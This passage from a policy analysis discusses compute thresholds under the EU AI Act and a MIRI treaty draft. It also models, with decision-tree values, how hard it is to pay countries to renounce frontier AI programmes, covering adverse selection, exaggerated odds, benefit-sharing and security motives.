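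MIRI describes the limits as its best guesses and continues to promote the draft, most recently in its *Summary* (2026). Adoption looks unlikely. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give a treaty banning frontier development "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. They oppose such a treaty, but Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will does not exist yet.

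The EU's limit is already law. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

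These duties make a European programme more expensive but do not remove a branch. Even if they doubled the cost of the base model in the worked tree, the programme would lose only about 0.5 of its value. Losing access to the European market would matter much more to a developer that relied on customers there.

The European Commission's guidelines on the Act add a relative limit. Its *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A government that adapts a large open-weight model would usually stay well below that limit.

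The Act requires the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure when technical progress makes it necessary. France and Germany wanted a higher limit to reduce the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). In February 2026 the Commission listed a review among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, with tens of models about to pass the limit, it had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU amended the Act in May 2026, but the 10²⁵ figure appears to be unchanged. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes changes to deadlines for other parts of the law.

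Governments and treaty designers want to move fixed limits in opposite directions. France and Germany want to raise the limit because ordinary commercial models now exceed it, while MIRI wants a low limit because smaller training runs will come to produce more dangerous models. A country that bases a promise on a fixed limit should therefore find out who can change that limit and in which direction.

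### Paying a country to stop

A country can give up only what it would otherwise have done. Suppose two countries have identical programmes, except that one has a 10% chance of succeeding at the frontier attempt and the other 5%. The first gives up 12.6 by promising never to make the attempt. The second would not have started, so it gives up nothing, but it has a strong incentive to claim that its odds are also 10%. If a buyer offers both countries 12.6, it pays 25.2 for one change of plan. Buyers of carbon offsets face the same problem when they pay a landowner to preserve a forest that nobody was going to cut down.

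Exaggerating the odds becomes more profitable as the programme advances. Each extra percentage point claimed adds 3.9 to the price before the programme starts and 10 once a base model exists. The government may not be lying, since the evidence is consistent with a very wide range of odds.

The buyer could ask for proof, for example by paying only once the chips are in place. The 10% country would then need at least 32.0. But at that price the 5% country should also start a programme, and the buyer would be paying to end a programme that its own offer had prompted. The 5% country would pay for people and chips, collect 32.0 if both stages succeeded and still be free to build a base model. The offer would raise the value of its programme from nothing to 12.6, as much as the 10% country's.

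The buyer would have to offer no more than about 6.4 to avoid attracting the 5% country, and the 10% country would refuse that. No single payment at that date would attract the 10% country without also attracting the 5% country, because chips cost far less than the promise is worth.

Some evidence is harder to imitate than other evidence:

- **Money spent** is the weakest. Budgets mix announcements with contracts and payments, and a government can use a data centre or a power connection for something else.
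- **Chips delivered** are easier to verify. The MIRI draft would require countries to register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in their large clusters every 90 days. But a country can resell chips, or use them to run foreign models.
- **Models released** reveal the most about a team's skill, if inspectors can confirm that the team trained the model from scratch. The draft's requirement to show them the training code and data would help.

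In the earlier example with strong and weak programmes, a country that has built a base model has, on average, a 15% chance of success at the frontier, which makes the attempt worth about 92. Suppose each government knows which type of programme it has, but the buyer does not. The government of a strong programme would refuse an offer of 92 because its attempt is worth 120, while the government of a weak one would accept because it would not make the attempt anyway. A buyer offering the average price would therefore get only worthless promises, a problem economists call adverse selection.

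One remedy is to pay only for programmes that had bought their chips before anyone proposed the payments. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, listed the warships its members had to scrap by name. A ship that exists is better evidence than a plan to build one. However, a cut-off date works only once, because governments that expect a second round of payments have a reason to buy chips beforehand.

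Another remedy is to refund what a country spent on the assets it gives up. No country would start a programme just to get a refund, but a refund of 4 for the chips would not persuade a serious government to abandon an option worth 32.0.

Research on benefit-sharing, or giving other countries a share in AI's gains, suggests a third approach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes sharing AI resources and technology as an incentive for states behind the frontier to join a treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would give members influence over a joint project and a share of its profits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a collaborative that would give states legitimate access to advanced AI. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure.

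If every member receives the same benefits, no country gains by exaggerating its odds or starting a programme. But equal benefits attract the countries with the least to give up. A package worth 5 would persuade a country with 8% odds that has not yet started, which would accept 4.7. It would not persuade the one with 10% odds, let alone a country that already has chips. Negotiators would probably need equal benefits for most countries and separate deals with the few whose programmes are demonstrably advanced. Those few would still have the same reasons to exaggerate.

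### When security and status matter more

Some would object that governments do not make this decision by calculating option values. Woodward and Rogoyski write that building national capability is becoming a "strategic imperative", because a foreign government can withdraw access in days. Abecassis and colleagues present a choice between "dependency" on American or Chinese models and "weakness" without them. The nuclear record also supports the objection, since threats and the lack of a protector were associated with seeking weapons. A government in that position might refuse any sum of money, and one that saw a national model as a matter of prestige might continue even when the odds in the tree did not justify it.

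The usual reply is that security and status can enter the tree as payoffs. The 1,000 in the worked tree already includes security. If a government values independence at a further 200, the price of renouncing the frontier attempt rises from 12.6 to 20.4 if the attempt has not started, and from 40 to 60 once a base model exists. The tree can also include a programme's value as a bargaining chip. Abecassis and colleagues call frontier models "valuable cards" in future negotiations, so a government that expects to be paid for giving one up has a reason to build it.

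This reply works only if the government states its payoffs before it sees the tree's result. Otherwise, an analyst can justify any decision by adding enough for prestige. One safeguard is to compare the figure with what the government has paid for independence elsewhere, such as in defence or energy. A ministry that values independence from foreign AI at 200 but would not pay 5 for reserve power stations has probably chosen the number to suit the programme.

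Some motives also concern the promise itself. A government may find it humiliating to accept a limit that the United States and China have set for others but not for themselves. It would feel that humiliation on signing, however likely its programme was to succeed, so an analyst has to add it separately to the price of renunciation. A treaty that also binds the United States and China, as the MIRI draft would, should reduce the humiliation.

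Joint renunciation is harder to model because each country's payoff depends on what the others promise. If a government mainly fears falling behind its rivals, it loses less by renouncing when they promise to do the same. If it mainly wants prestige or market share, it loses more, because it would have had fewer competitors at the frontier. A decision tree for one country treats the others' choices as chance events, so it cannot show how one country's promise would change the others' decisions. To value a joint renunciation, an analyst would need to build a tree for each country and solve them together.

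Compensation also has to match the motive. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access to foreign models. A government that fears a cut-off could value a guarantee it believed more than cash, but the cut-off of June 2026 gives it reason to doubt one. The guarantee would be more credible if the country held something it could use without the supplier's permission, such as a copy of the model on its own chips. That would give the country much of the fallback value of a national programme, but the supplier would have to give up the control that made the guarantee necessary.
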